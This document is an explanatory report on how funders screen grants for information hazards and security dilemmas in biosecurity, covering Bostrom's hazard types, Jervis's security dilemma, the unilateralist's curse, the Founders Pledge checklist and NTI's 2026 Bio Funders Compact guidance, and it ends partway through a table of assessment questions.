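# How grantmakers screen funding decisions for information hazards and security dilemmas

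## Information hazards, security dilemmas and the funder's part in both

Before paying people to do research, build things or run campaigns, grantmakers such as government agencies and private foundations normally check that the applicant is competent and honest, that the budget adds up and that the work would do some good. Those checks can miss two kinds of harm. The work may spread knowledge that helps someone cause a catastrophe, or it may look threatening to a rival, who then starts a competing programme. To catch such cases, some funders use a screen, a set of questions about a proposal that helps them decide whether to review it more closely, attach conditions or refuse it.

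Most of the experience with information hazards comes from the life sciences, where dual-use research (research that can be used for both good and harm) is common. Knowledge about pathogens that could start a pandemic helps people develop countermeasures, but it also helps anyone who wants to use disease as a weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) concludes that no clear line separates purely harmful biological information from the rest. Funders therefore have to use judgement rather than rely on a blacklist.

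### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which also causes harm, but is otherwise very broad. Bostrom's examples include the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon and a spoiler that ruins a story.

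People who work on biosecurity usually need a narrower definition of "information hazard" than Bostrom's. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) use the term for true information that makes a global biological catastrophe more likely if it falls into the wrong hands. They call this definition "broader" because they are comparing it with one that covers information hazardous merely to know or think about. It is still much narrower than Bostrom's, and it is the relevant definition for a screen aimed at catastrophes.

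Bostrom also classifies information hazards by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough because a capable reader can work out the details alone. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that was already public but obscure, which saves an adversary from searching through the many ways of doing harm for the few that would work best.

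The type of hazard determines which remedies can work. Cutting the technical details from a paper addresses a data hazard, but readers can still learn the idea. Editing does very little against an attention hazard, since the details are already public. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. This is unusually direct evidence, though it is one man's account of his group's motives. According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, citations of an already public hazard each seem nearly harmless but together put dangerous details within everyone's reach.

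The severity of an information hazard depends on what the information adds to what is already available, and on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues compare misuse to a puzzle in which the hardest missing piece is the most dangerous one to supply. If the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated states, an easy discovery is fairly safe to share, because they have probably made it already. Sharing the same discovery may be more dangerous if the worry is a large number of unskilled people, most of whom might never make it on their own.

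Bakerlee and Alexanian use invented numbers to argue against a common defence of publishing, that the information "will come out anyway". Suppose one weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years regardless. Publicising it today lengthens the period of exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. They put the extra risk at 2.5 percentage points. Since the 5% is a share of the total risk, the increase is really 2.5% of that total, but this is still a lot for one disclosure.

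### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each acquires power to protect itself from the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the outcome as a tightening spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

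A security dilemma can arise without anyone having bad intentions. In Jervis's example, Britain wanted a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that large could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, so other states had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

Jervis then identified two variables that affect how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He suggested testing this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is offence-defence distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell whether a capability is meant for defence or attack. Together, the two variables give four situations.

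| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell defensive from offensive preparations** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and arms races are likely | A milder dilemma: both sides can often find a level of arms that leaves them secure |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; a rival's offensive arms give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

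Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case because leaders believed that attack had the advantage and acted on that belief. The technology of the day actually favoured defence, as the trenches soon showed. For a funder, this means that what a rival government believes about a project matters more than the project's purpose.

Much dual-use research belongs in the upper row of the table. Whether attack or defence has the advantage in biology is harder to say, and the answer probably differs between pathogens. Jervis's discussion of missile submarines comes closest to a funder's problem, since it concerns research itself. One side's missile submarines do not threaten the other's, so both can keep them for retaliation without causing alarm. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could give up research on hunting submarines, but then it would not know what the rival might be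 able to do, and could not be confident that its own submarines were safe. Defensive biology has the same difficulty, because studying a threat is a way to prepare for it, but to outsiders it can look like a way to acquire it. Critics raised a similar suspicion about Insect Allies, an American programme presented as crop protection.

The security dilemma does not explain every rivalry. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise on realising that Jervis himself did not think it had caused the Cold War. Some rivals want more than security. Britain and France kept a relaxed military posture between the wars, which would have been appropriate if Germany had been content with its position, but it was not. A funder's restraint can therefore calm a rival that is acting out of fear, but it will do little about one with wider ambitions.

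### Where a grant can leak or signal

Funders choose what research to ask for and on what terms to pay for it. After scientists recreated horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, NTI wrote in *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks* that those who fund research must take responsibility for mitigating risk, along with those who conduct and publish it. Funders can reduce or increase that risk at several points in a grant.

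A funder can contribute to information hazards and security dilemmas as early as its call for proposals. A call that names a specific threat shows readers which danger a well-informed organisation worries about most. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Rival governments read such documents too. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. A government can draw the same conclusion from a request for research. A funder reveals far less by calling for threat-agnostic work, meaning protections such as better masks or cleaner indoor air that do not depend on knowing which threat will come.

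A funder can create an information hazard through its own application form. If the form asks every applicant how someone might misuse their project, the answers together make a catalogue of misuse, probably stored in an ordinary grants database that holds both refused and funded proposals. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people who contact them with a concern to leave sensitive details out of forms and emails, and to arrange a more secure conversation. A grant form can similarly ask applicants to state only that a concern exists and roughly how serious it is. If the funder needs the details, applicants can provide them by another route.

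Reviewing a proposal requires people who understand the science, but each additional reader could pass it on. Screening at this stage is still easier than acting later, because the hazardous result does not yet exist. Lewis and colleagues urge funders and others to predict hazards before the work begins, and to use official lists of dangerous agents and experiments as prompts for caution while recognising that they will miss some cases. They also think uncertainty should usually count against a project, since underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. Refusals also need discretion, because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

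Once a funder decides to make a grant, it can attach a risk mitigation condition, a safeguard it requires before or during the grant, such as a review before publication. This condition may conflict with the funder's own standard terms. Lewis and colleagues point out that life-science funders increasingly require grantees to put their data in the public domain, while some also have dual-use policies that encourage grantees to think about information hazards. A scientist can be subject to both. The funder should settle which takes priority before it pays out the grant, because a late attempt at secrecy often causes a public dispute that draws attention to the information. Conditions can also reassure a rival by ruling out a capability that would worry it, but only if the rival can find out about them.

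Announcing a grant reveals who is paying, which can change how outsiders interpret the project. Bostrom calls this a signalling hazard, in which the act of communicating reveals, or seems to reveal, something about the sender. A study of a crop disease may look like agricultural research if a farming ministry funds it, but like weapons research if a defence agency does. A funder can avoid the publicity by not announcing the grant, but if a journalist later uncovers it, the funder's silence becomes grounds for suspicion.

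Most of the famous disputes have been about publishing results, and by that stage the options are poor. In 2001, Australian researchers working on mouse population control published a mousepox result that led others to fear that the smallpox vaccine could be made ineffective. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might make the same discovery without recognising the danger. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on smallpox drugs, while another Australian group thought the result was predictable and the experiment should never have been done. Lewis and colleagues argue that disclosure needs stronger justification when the worst case threatens civilisation, as it might here.

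### One mistaken funder among ten

A funder may correctly refuse a harmful project, and the applicant may then take it to another funder. This creates the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful action to be taken when any one of many independent actors can take it and only one needs to misjudge it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this with actors who all want the common good and have no bias towards optimism. Each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the most favourable estimate determines whether the project goes ahead.

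If each of *N* funders has a probability *p* of wrongly backing a harmful project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 5% error rate, that chance is about 40% for ten funders (1 − 0.95^10) and about 64% for twenty.

The calculation changes if the funders consult each other and agree that a project needs at least two independent supporters, or a majority. This rule has a drawback for good but unusual projects, such as one that each funder has only a 30% chance of recognising as good.

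| Rule among ten funders | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good but unusual project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 40% | 97% |
| At least two must agree | 9% | 85% |
| At least six must agree | about 3 in a million | 5% |

On these made-up figures, requiring a second opinion removes most of the danger and blocks fairly few good projects. Requiring a majority vote removes practically all of the danger, but it also blocks nearly every good project that most funders fail to understand. Vetoes are no safer for good projects. If each of ten funders has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, and one objection is enough to block it, the project has about a 40% chance of being blocked.

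The tiny figure in the bottom row deserves little weight because it assumes that funders err independently, whereas real funders hire the same advisers and read the same reports. If all ten always erred together, the harmful project would go ahead 5% of the time under every rule, so voting would not reduce the risk. An adviser who thinks differently would help in that case.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of consulting, which is that sharing the facts may itself be the disclosure the parties want to avoid. A funder can still raise its own bar without consulting anyone. In Bostrom and colleagues' worked case, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor would proceed with any project whose estimated value is above zero, but two actors should each require more than 0.54, and four actors more than 1. *Rational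 unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects agents who fail to allow for it, rather than agents as such.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, building on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Plenty of progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had polled his colleagues with security clearance. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The objection seems right for ordinary grants, since a funder that polls its peers about everything will fund dull work. It is weaker for the few projects whose failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, where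 a long run of beneficial mavericks is poor evidence about the next one.

*Horsepox synthesis* (Lewis, 2018) asks whether the horsepox work was a case of the unilateralist's curse. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) reports that the scientists had pharmaceutical industry funding, so an agreement among public funders alone might not have stopped them. Broader agreement is possible, at least for a while. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists accepted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until the Asilomar conference drew up guidelines the following February.

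### When secrecy and reassurance conflict

Limiting information hazards can conflict with easing a security dilemma, even within a single grant. The first requires that fewer people know the details, while the second requires that a suspicious rival see enough to be satisfied that the work is defensive. Secrecy about a study of dangerous pathogens, for example, keeps the findings from terrorists but also withholds evidence that might have convinced a foreign government that the study was harmless. In Jervis's terms, secrecy lowers distinguishability and moves the project towards the upper row of the table.

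Secrecy can also hurt defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from potential attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained strains, their tests showed that existing antitoxins did work.

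Sometimes the two hazards make each other worse. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this fear overcame his caution. He confided in colleagues, which, by the account of Bostrom and colleagues, set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom describes a slower version, in which a country that is already far ahead hurries to invent the next weapon, the knowledge leaks, and both sides reach a more destructive level of arms sooner.

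A funder can ease the conflict by publishing a project's purpose, sponsor, safety rules and forbidden lines of work while withholding the technical details. Lewis and colleagues suggest similar intermediate measures, such as verifying who gets access to particular information. But a rival that already distrusts the funder will discount its statements of purpose, and may accept only the technical details as proof. The conflict is mildest for threat-agnostic work, since a funder can show anyone a mask or an air filter. Bakerlee and Alexanian still advise some care with such work, because certain vaccine technologies that work against many diseases raise dual-use concerns.

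## The Founders Pledge checklist for grantmakers

The preference for threat-agnostic work is also central to *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), a guide for philanthropists on preventing the worst pandemics. It includes a "grantmaker dilemma checklist" to screen for both information hazards and security dilemmas. Christian Ruhl wrote the guide for Founders Pledge, where he led work on global catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, and its members have pledged over $10 billion. Ruhl has a master's degree in international relations, which may explain why his biosecurity guide emphasizes the security dilemma, an idea from the study of arms races.

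A donor who made a fortune in software is unlikely to employ a virologist or a defence analyst, and so probably needs written questions more than a government agency does. Such donors may also matter more than their budgets suggest. Ruhl estimated that less than 2% of government spending on health security is relevant to preventing catastrophic biological events, and a former senior American policymaker told him that the work would not get funded without philanthropists. If there are so few funders, one donor's refusal is more likely to stop a harmful project than it would be among many independent funders, but one donor's poor judgement can also do more damage.

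Ruhl drew on interviews with policymakers and experts, and on data about pandemic funding. Two grantmakers, Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, then reviewed the report. According to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*, their reviews appear on pages 9 to 11 of the 121-page report. Reviewers who make similar decisions themselves are well placed to spot impractical advice, but they are less likely to question assumptions that the whole field shares. The field is also small. Snyder-Beattie co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* with Lewis and colleagues, and Ruhl moved to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in 2025.

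The checklist is in the full report. Founders Pledge's published summaries explain its purpose but don't list its questions. They do give the criteria Founders Pledge recommends for choosing grants, which also cover information hazards and security dilemmas. Inferring the checklist items from these criteria would be guesswork, because the criteria describe the kind of project to prefer rather than what to ask about a particular proposal.

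### The selection criteria

Ruhl calls his criteria "impact multipliers", rules of thumb for choosing between projects when nobody can calculate their cost-effectiveness with much confidence. Most concern how much good a grant would do. Ruhl advises donors to concentrate on worst-case pandemics, because the few largest outbreaks do more harm than all the smaller ones together. He also advises them to prefer prevention to response in most cases, use advocacy to redirect government money, and favour projects whose early benefits will keep political support.

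In its last criterion, Founders Pledge advises donors to avoid information hazards and to prioritise projects that have low dual-use potential and are easy to identify as defensive rather than offensive. The aim is to keep grants from fuelling a security dilemma or doing more harm than good.

A project can do well on distinguishability, one of Jervis's two variables, and badly on the other criteria, or the reverse. A public report on gaps in a hospital's defences is obviously defensive, so it should not alarm a foreign government, but it could help an attacker. A secret laboratory that makes only vaccines may give an attacker no useful information but still alarm a neighbouring state.

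Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* gives a different kind of reason for preferring threat-agnostic work. Its main argument is that defenders cannot predict the threat. Some foundations and the American government have traditionally listed dangerous pathogens and developed countermeasures against each, but an intelligent adversary can choose something that is not on the list. Broad protection avoids this problem and is also safer to discuss.

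These criteria describe what donors should prefer, but the summaries don't specify a level of hazard at which a donor should refuse. "Prioritise" suggests weighing considerations against each other, so donors might fund a sufficiently promising project despite a serious hazard. A screen needs a rule for such cases and someone to apply it. By comparison, NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) starts with a quick screen, followed by a detailed assessment if necessary, and then mitigation.

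### Germicidal light, masks and research on a known virus

Founders Pledge works through one comparison, between funding a vaccine for a known virus that could cause a pandemic and funding germicidal ultraviolet light, which disinfects indoor air. It leans towards the light because the light works against more pathogens, receives less attention, and would be more useful against an engineered threat that nobody had foreseen. These are all reasons to expect more benefit from the light, and none depends on the vaccine research being dangerous.

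This table applies the hazard criteria to the same choice, with protective equipment added. The judgements follow from the criteria and are not ratings from Founders Pledge.

| Criterion | Germicidal light | Protective equipment | Research on one known threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dual-use potential** | Low: a lamp that disinfects air is of little use in an attack | Low, although a mask also protects an attacker | Varies widely: low for producing an established vaccine, high for studying what makes a virus dangerous |
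| **Offence-defence distinguishability** | High: anyone can inspect a lamp on a ceiling | High for masks in a hospital, lower for a large military stockpile | Often low: a defensive laboratory may handle the same pathogen as a weapons laboratory |
| **Information hazards** | Few, unless tests publicise where the protection fails | Few, with the same exception | Often substantial: even the choice of threat can be informative |
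| **Threat-agnostic** | Yes, among airborne diseases | Largely, among airborne diseases | No |

Ultraviolet light does well on every row. It also has an obvious civilian purpose, which makes a military interpretation less likely. In a later report for Founders Pledge, Bettle and Ruhl note that people have long used ultraviolet light to treat water, and that using it on indoor air could reduce everyday disease as well as protect against a catastrophic pandemic. But a project can satisfy every hazard criterion and still achieve nothing. It remains uncertain how safe, affordable and effective the light would be in ordinary buildings, and a donor has to investigate that separately.

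Protective equipment looks almost as good. Snyder-Beattie told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that masks would be among the most cost-effective ways to prevent respiratory infection if their price fell to $10. With a shelf life of 20 years, each would cost about 50 cents a year. He said the United States spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence, and that a mask for every American would cost 1% of that. For 340 million people it would be closer to 2%, which is still a small share.

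The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. A mask stockpile large enough for a whole population could worry a rival for the same reason, since it would also protect that population from a biological weapon its own government released. In peacetime, a rival seems unlikely to see a stockpile this way, because ordinary outbreaks give governments a good reason to buy masks. A donor paying for a better hospital mask can probably ignore this risk, but one lobbying a defence ministry to buy 300 million masks might do better to approach the health ministry.

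The third column covers activities too varied to judge together. Manufacturing more of an existing vaccine reveals very little, while research into how a virus might become more dangerous could be the most hazardous work a biosecurity donor ever considers. Even a vaccine can cause alarm if a country gives it only to soldiers, because an attacker would also vaccinate its troops against a rare disease. The criteria would count against much of this research, but a donor would still have to ask who will receive the results and whether outsiders can see what the laboratory is doing.

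### Precautions in the text itself

Because of his subject, Ruhl had to apply the same caution to his own writing, and Founders Pledge lists five precautions he took. He avoided specific biological threats and anything resembling a blueprint, which deals with the most obvious data hazards. He also discussed the features of risky pathogens only in abstract terms. This matters because terrorists may lack ideas as well as technical details. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish worry in particular about ideas passing from biology researchers to terrorists or governments, who may have trouble developing them on their own.

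Ruhl also neither disclosed specific weaknesses in biodefence nor drew attention to them. He used well-known historical examples whenever possible. "Well-known" is a better standard than "public", since repeating an obscure public fact can create an attention hazard. He asked reviewers to look out for hazardous information before the report was published. Readers could also write to him with concerns, but only after publication.

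A funder could easily adopt all five for its calls for proposals and grant announcements. They work best on details and can do little about the report's main message, that engineered pandemics could bring down civilisation and that governments are not ready. According to al-Zawahiri's email, al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons after hearing its enemies express a similar concern. The message is Ruhl's reason for asking donors to give, so he could hardly have left it out, and the best he could do was keep it general.

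Even general statements require judgement. To show how varied the threat is, Founders Pledge mentions a few unusual types of agent and disease that terrorists might choose. The examples contain no technical detail and would not surprise a specialist, so they arguably comply with the precautions. But an idea hazard does not depend on detail, and Founders Pledge could have argued for threat-agnostic protection without them.

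### Whether the safest projects are also the most effective

Founders Pledge maintains that handling dangerous information responsibly does not prevent discussion of effective philanthropy, because threat-agnostic projects also happen to be high-impact. This seems right for a published guide to masks and lights, since a donor can understand why cleaner air would help without reading about any particular virus. But a funder that screens grants relies on a stronger claim, that refusing hazardous projects would sacrifice little of value.

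Some overlap is likely. Broad protection is worth more when nobody knows which threat will come, and defenders can develop much of it without investigating particular threats. It can also be ready sooner. Ruhl quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who leads SecureBio (an organisation Founders Pledge recommends), as saying that a vaccine would take months to make and distribute. In his 2022 paper for GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, Esvelt therefore argues that every essential worker should have protective equipment that works against any pandemic. He also argues that untargeted sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular germ, can reliably detect any threat that spreads exponentially. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a forum post labelled as a draft, suggests that more people should perhaps work on such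 protections.

Some of the overlap comes from how Ruhl chose his projects, though. He counts being threat-agnostic and having low dual-use potential as marks of an effective project, so the projects he recommends were already selected for both. The fact that they are both safe and promising is therefore weak evidence that the two qualities go together. A fairer test would rank projects by expected benefit alone, then check how many of the best ones were hazardous.

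DNA synthesis screening would probably rank near the top of such a ranking, and it is the most awkward case for the claim because Founders Pledge recommends it. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and whether the sequence is dangerous. Esvelt estimates that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorised access by a factor of more than 100. Checking customers requires no knowledge of particular pathogens, but checking sequences requires someone to decide which ones are dangerous, and a list of those would interest the people screening is meant to stop. The sensible response is to restrict access to the list, because a funder that avoided all information hazards would have to give up one of the best projects available.

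Research on specific threats can also be worth the money. The COVID-19 vaccines, which saved millions of lives, each targeted a single virus. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, where one of Ruhl's reviewers worked, gave the University of Utah $427,900 for work on antiviral drugs against henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah virus. Nothing suggests that the project was hazardous. One grant is weak evidence of a funder's overall priorities, but this one does show that Open Philanthropy saw value in drugs for a particular group of viruses.

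Masks and lamps are also less "threat-agnostic" than the term suggests, because they mainly stop airborne diseases. If the threat is as unpredictable as Founders Pledge argues, some possible threats will spread in other ways, and a specific drug or vaccine might be the best defence against them. Platform technologies, which let manufacturers quickly adapt a vaccine or drug to a new disease, could help. Founders Pledge lists them among promising opportunities, but notes large uncertainties about how well medical countermeasures would work in the worst cases. The versatility that makes these platforms useful can also make them unsafe, as Bakerlee and Alexanian warn in discussing dual-use vaccine technology.

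Describing threats only in general terms can also weaken advocacy. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, told Ruhl that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue". Officials who are tired of the subject may want to hear about a concrete danger before they spend money on it, and an advocate who doesn't describe one will sometimes fail to get a protective measure funded.

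As long as good projects in masks, air disinfection and early warning need money, a donor with a few million dollars can spend all of it there and give up very little by avoiding hazardous research. Governments and the largest foundations cannot all do the same, because somebody has to develop treatments for known diseases and decide which DNA orders to block. For them, the choice is often which safeguards to require.

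### The grants that followed

Founders Pledge put $3 million towards setting up IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. IBBIS's first major project is an international system for DNA synthesis screening, a field that unavoidably involves sensitive information. Founders Pledge gave a twentieth as much, $150,000, to Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on technological bottlenecks in pandemic preparedness.

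The published reasons for supporting IBBIS have little to do with the hazard criteria. Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science* cites the need for better screening, interviews with experts and policymakers, and the organisation's origins and leadership. NTI's biosecurity programme incubated IBBIS. Piers Millett, who leads IBBIS, previously worked on the treaty that bans biological weapons and co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, so he knows information hazards unusually well. The recommendation does not mention the checklist, and there is no public evidence that it decided the grant. Someone may have used the checklist privately, or thought it unnecessary for such a well-informed grantee.

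Founders Pledge recommended unrestricted funding for the first three years of IBBIS, which is sensible for a new organisation that cannot yet predict its costs. With unrestricted funding, however, the funder does not choose individual projects and so cannot screen each one for information hazards in advance. Its main protection against these hazards is then the judgement of the people it funds.

Later grants do not clarify how Founders Pledge uses the checklist. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) records $1.67 million in grants to ten organisations that year, across nuclear risk, biosecurity, AI and other areas. It also mentions support for backchannel diplomacy, in which unofficial contacts keep rival governments talking. Such grants are meant to ease a security dilemma directly. However, a list of successful applicants cannot show whether the checklist led Founders Pledge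 to reject any others.

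## The Bio Funders Compact and its 2026 guidance for reviewing proposals

Foundations that fund laboratory research have to decide on individual proposals for work on dangerous pathogens, and a general preference for funding masks and lamps is not enough to make those decisions. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published detailed guidance to help these funders screen proposals. It supports the Bio Funders Compact, a pledge by funders to review biological research for safety and security before they pay for it.

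### From a London meeting to the Compact

In June 2018 the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds medical research, hosted a meeting in London with NTI and the World Economic Forum. Experts there worried that nobody required grantees to meet minimum biosecurity standards or assess the risks of their own research. That October, the Wellcome Trust and NTI published *Standards for Funders and Grantees to Identify and Mitigate Biological Risks* (2018), which used the recreated horsepox virus as its example of research that might help someone with bad intentions. Many countries controlled access to dangerous agents but had no guidelines for judging experiments that create or modify them.

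Wellcome and NTI wanted researchers to look for risks while designing an experiment and to explain in the funding proposal how they would reduce them. An explicit procedure would then determine whether the benefits justified the remaining risk. One model was the safety form used by iGEM, a synthetic biology competition whose organisers assess each project before letting the team take part. Another was a 2015 statement in which Wellcome and two British research councils said they expected researchers to tell their funders when an experiment changed. Wellcome and NTI also hoped for recognised levels of biosecurity risk, like the containment levels laboratories already use.

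They planned to try out the new standards with at least one funder in 2020 and 2021. NTI also planned a working group for 2019 and widened its scope to include scientific publishers. There is no public record of whether the trial took place or what its results were. Six years after the London meeting, NTI was still saying that many funders did no rigorous biosecurity review and that funders had no agreed best practice to follow.

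NTI made that complaint in June 2024, when it launched the Compact at a conference in Sydney with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The founding signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that was about to open. NTI's launch announcement, *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research* (2024), could be read as counting NTI too, but NTI's later lists name only the three funders.

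### What the signatories promised

The Compact covers both biosafety, which means preventing accidents, and biosecurity, which means preventing deliberate misuse. Each signatory promises to:

1. review both before deciding whether to fund a project;
2. check afterwards whether the researchers it funds follow best practice;
3. write a plan for keeping the pledge that suits its own mission;
4. make a person or team responsible for the reviews;
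5. share good practice with other funders.

NTI lists clauses in grant agreements among the "examples of steps" that signatories can take, but the Compact does not require any particular clause. These clauses would require grantees to follow the safety rules that apply where they work, report accidents and near misses, and tell the funder if a change of plan creates new risks. They would also provide for a review of data and publications, and let the funder suspend or end the grant after a serious breach. This last power probably matters most, because without it a funder that learns of a problem can only try to persuade the grantee to fix it.

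Another suggestion, aimed at the unilateralist's curse, is that signatories share records of research they have chosen not to fund, so that a second funder would know to review the proposal more carefully before approving it. But the shared records would amount to a list of projects that experts considered too dangerous. Funders could reduce this risk by sharing only the applicant's name and a contact at the funder that refused.

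Signatories write their own plans, and the Compact has no penalty for failing to carry them out. Signatories can report their progress at the Bio Funders Forum, which NTI and CEPI organise. These terms should make the pledge easy to sign.

Few funders have signed the Compact. In August 2026 the project page, NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, still listed only the three founding signatories, and there has been no public sign of a fourth since. Other funders have shown interest. NTI reports that Open Philanthropy, the Kavli Foundation, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, CARB-X (which funds new antibiotics) and PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, also attended the first Forum in October 2024. After the second Forum, NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* described "a growing coalition of funders". More funders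 had joined the discussions, but the list of signatories had not grown.

Wellcome co-wrote the 2018 proposal and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) paid for the 2026 guidance, but neither is on the list of signatories. This does not prove they are careless, since a funder can review proposals carefully without signing. But three signatories can do little about a project that many others could fund. If three of the ten funders in the earlier example adopted a perfect screen, the chance that at least one of the ten would fund the harmful project would fall only from about 40% to about 30% (1 − 0.95^7).

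### The rapid screen

NTI previewed its *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* at the second Forum, in May 2025. Outside contributors included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the ethicist Alex John London, and Andrew Hebbeler, who directs biosecurity at CEPI. Contributors and signatories do not necessarily endorse all of the guidance.

A funder begins by asking whether the whole project will take place on computers. If so, NTI has no guidance to offer yet and refers the funder to other guidelines. For any other project, the funder looks for three triggers:

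- research on a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic or pandemic;
- modification of a biological agent that could reasonably be expected to make it capable of large-scale harm;
- research on an agent when nobody knows whether it could spread widely or cause severe harm.

A single trigger sends the proposal to the detailed assessment. A proposal with none goes through the funder's ordinary safety and ethics checks.

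According to NTI's blog *Risky Business*, this step takes "minutes, not weeks", and using the guidance doesn't require biosecurity expertise. That seems right for known pathogens, since a programme officer can look them up. Predicting what a modification might produce is harder, and a non-expert would rely heavily on the applicant, who has an interest in making the work sound safe.

Funders also need to check that the lists are still current. NTI's appendix refers them to several that other organisations maintain, including one in a 2024 American policy on dual-use research. Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* reports that a new policy has replaced the previous federal frameworks, apparently including the 2024 policy.

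All three triggers concern the agent in the laboratory, not what other people could learn from the results. A project with a fairly harmless agent and hazardous findings could therefore pass. Horsepox, the example from 2018, was not a known pandemic pathogen, and the scientists were working on a vaccine, not trying to make the virus more harmful. Much of the fear was that their work would help someone recreate smallpox. A cautious reviewer might flag horsepox as an agent of unknown risk, and the detailed assessment has a question about recreating extinct agents, but a hurried reviewer might never send the proposal on for that assessment.

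The guidance also covers only harm to people, so a project on a crop disease would normally set off none of the triggers, even if its results could help someone destroy a harvest.

### The detailed assessment

For a flagged proposal, the applicant has to make the case for going ahead. NTI advises funders to support research that could cause widespread harm only if it meets four core requirements:

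- The researchers can show that they will work safely, securely and responsibly.
- They can show that they have taken measures to minimise the remaining risk.
- They can give adequate assurances of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for sharing those benefits fairly around the world.
- They can show that no safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

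These requirements are demanding. Researchers doing basic work on viruses often cannot promise benefits in the near term, and NTI does not define how long that is. A strict funder could use this requirement to refuse nearly all such work, while a lenient one might accept a claim that the results will eventually help vaccine developers. Read literally, the last requirement means applicants must prove a negative. Funders will probably settle for evidence that the applicant seriously considered the obvious alternatives.

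The funder then works through a longer set of questions. NTI arranges them under magnitude of harm, probability of harm, and risks and benefits. This table groups them by subject instead.

| Subject | What the funder asks | What it helps the funder judge |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent** | Could it spread well beyond current levels of infection? If little is known about it, does it resemble viruses that have passed from animals to people? | Magnitude |
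| **The expected result** | Could the work make an agent more harmful, more transmissible, or harder to detect or treat? Could it bring back an extinct one? | Magnitude |
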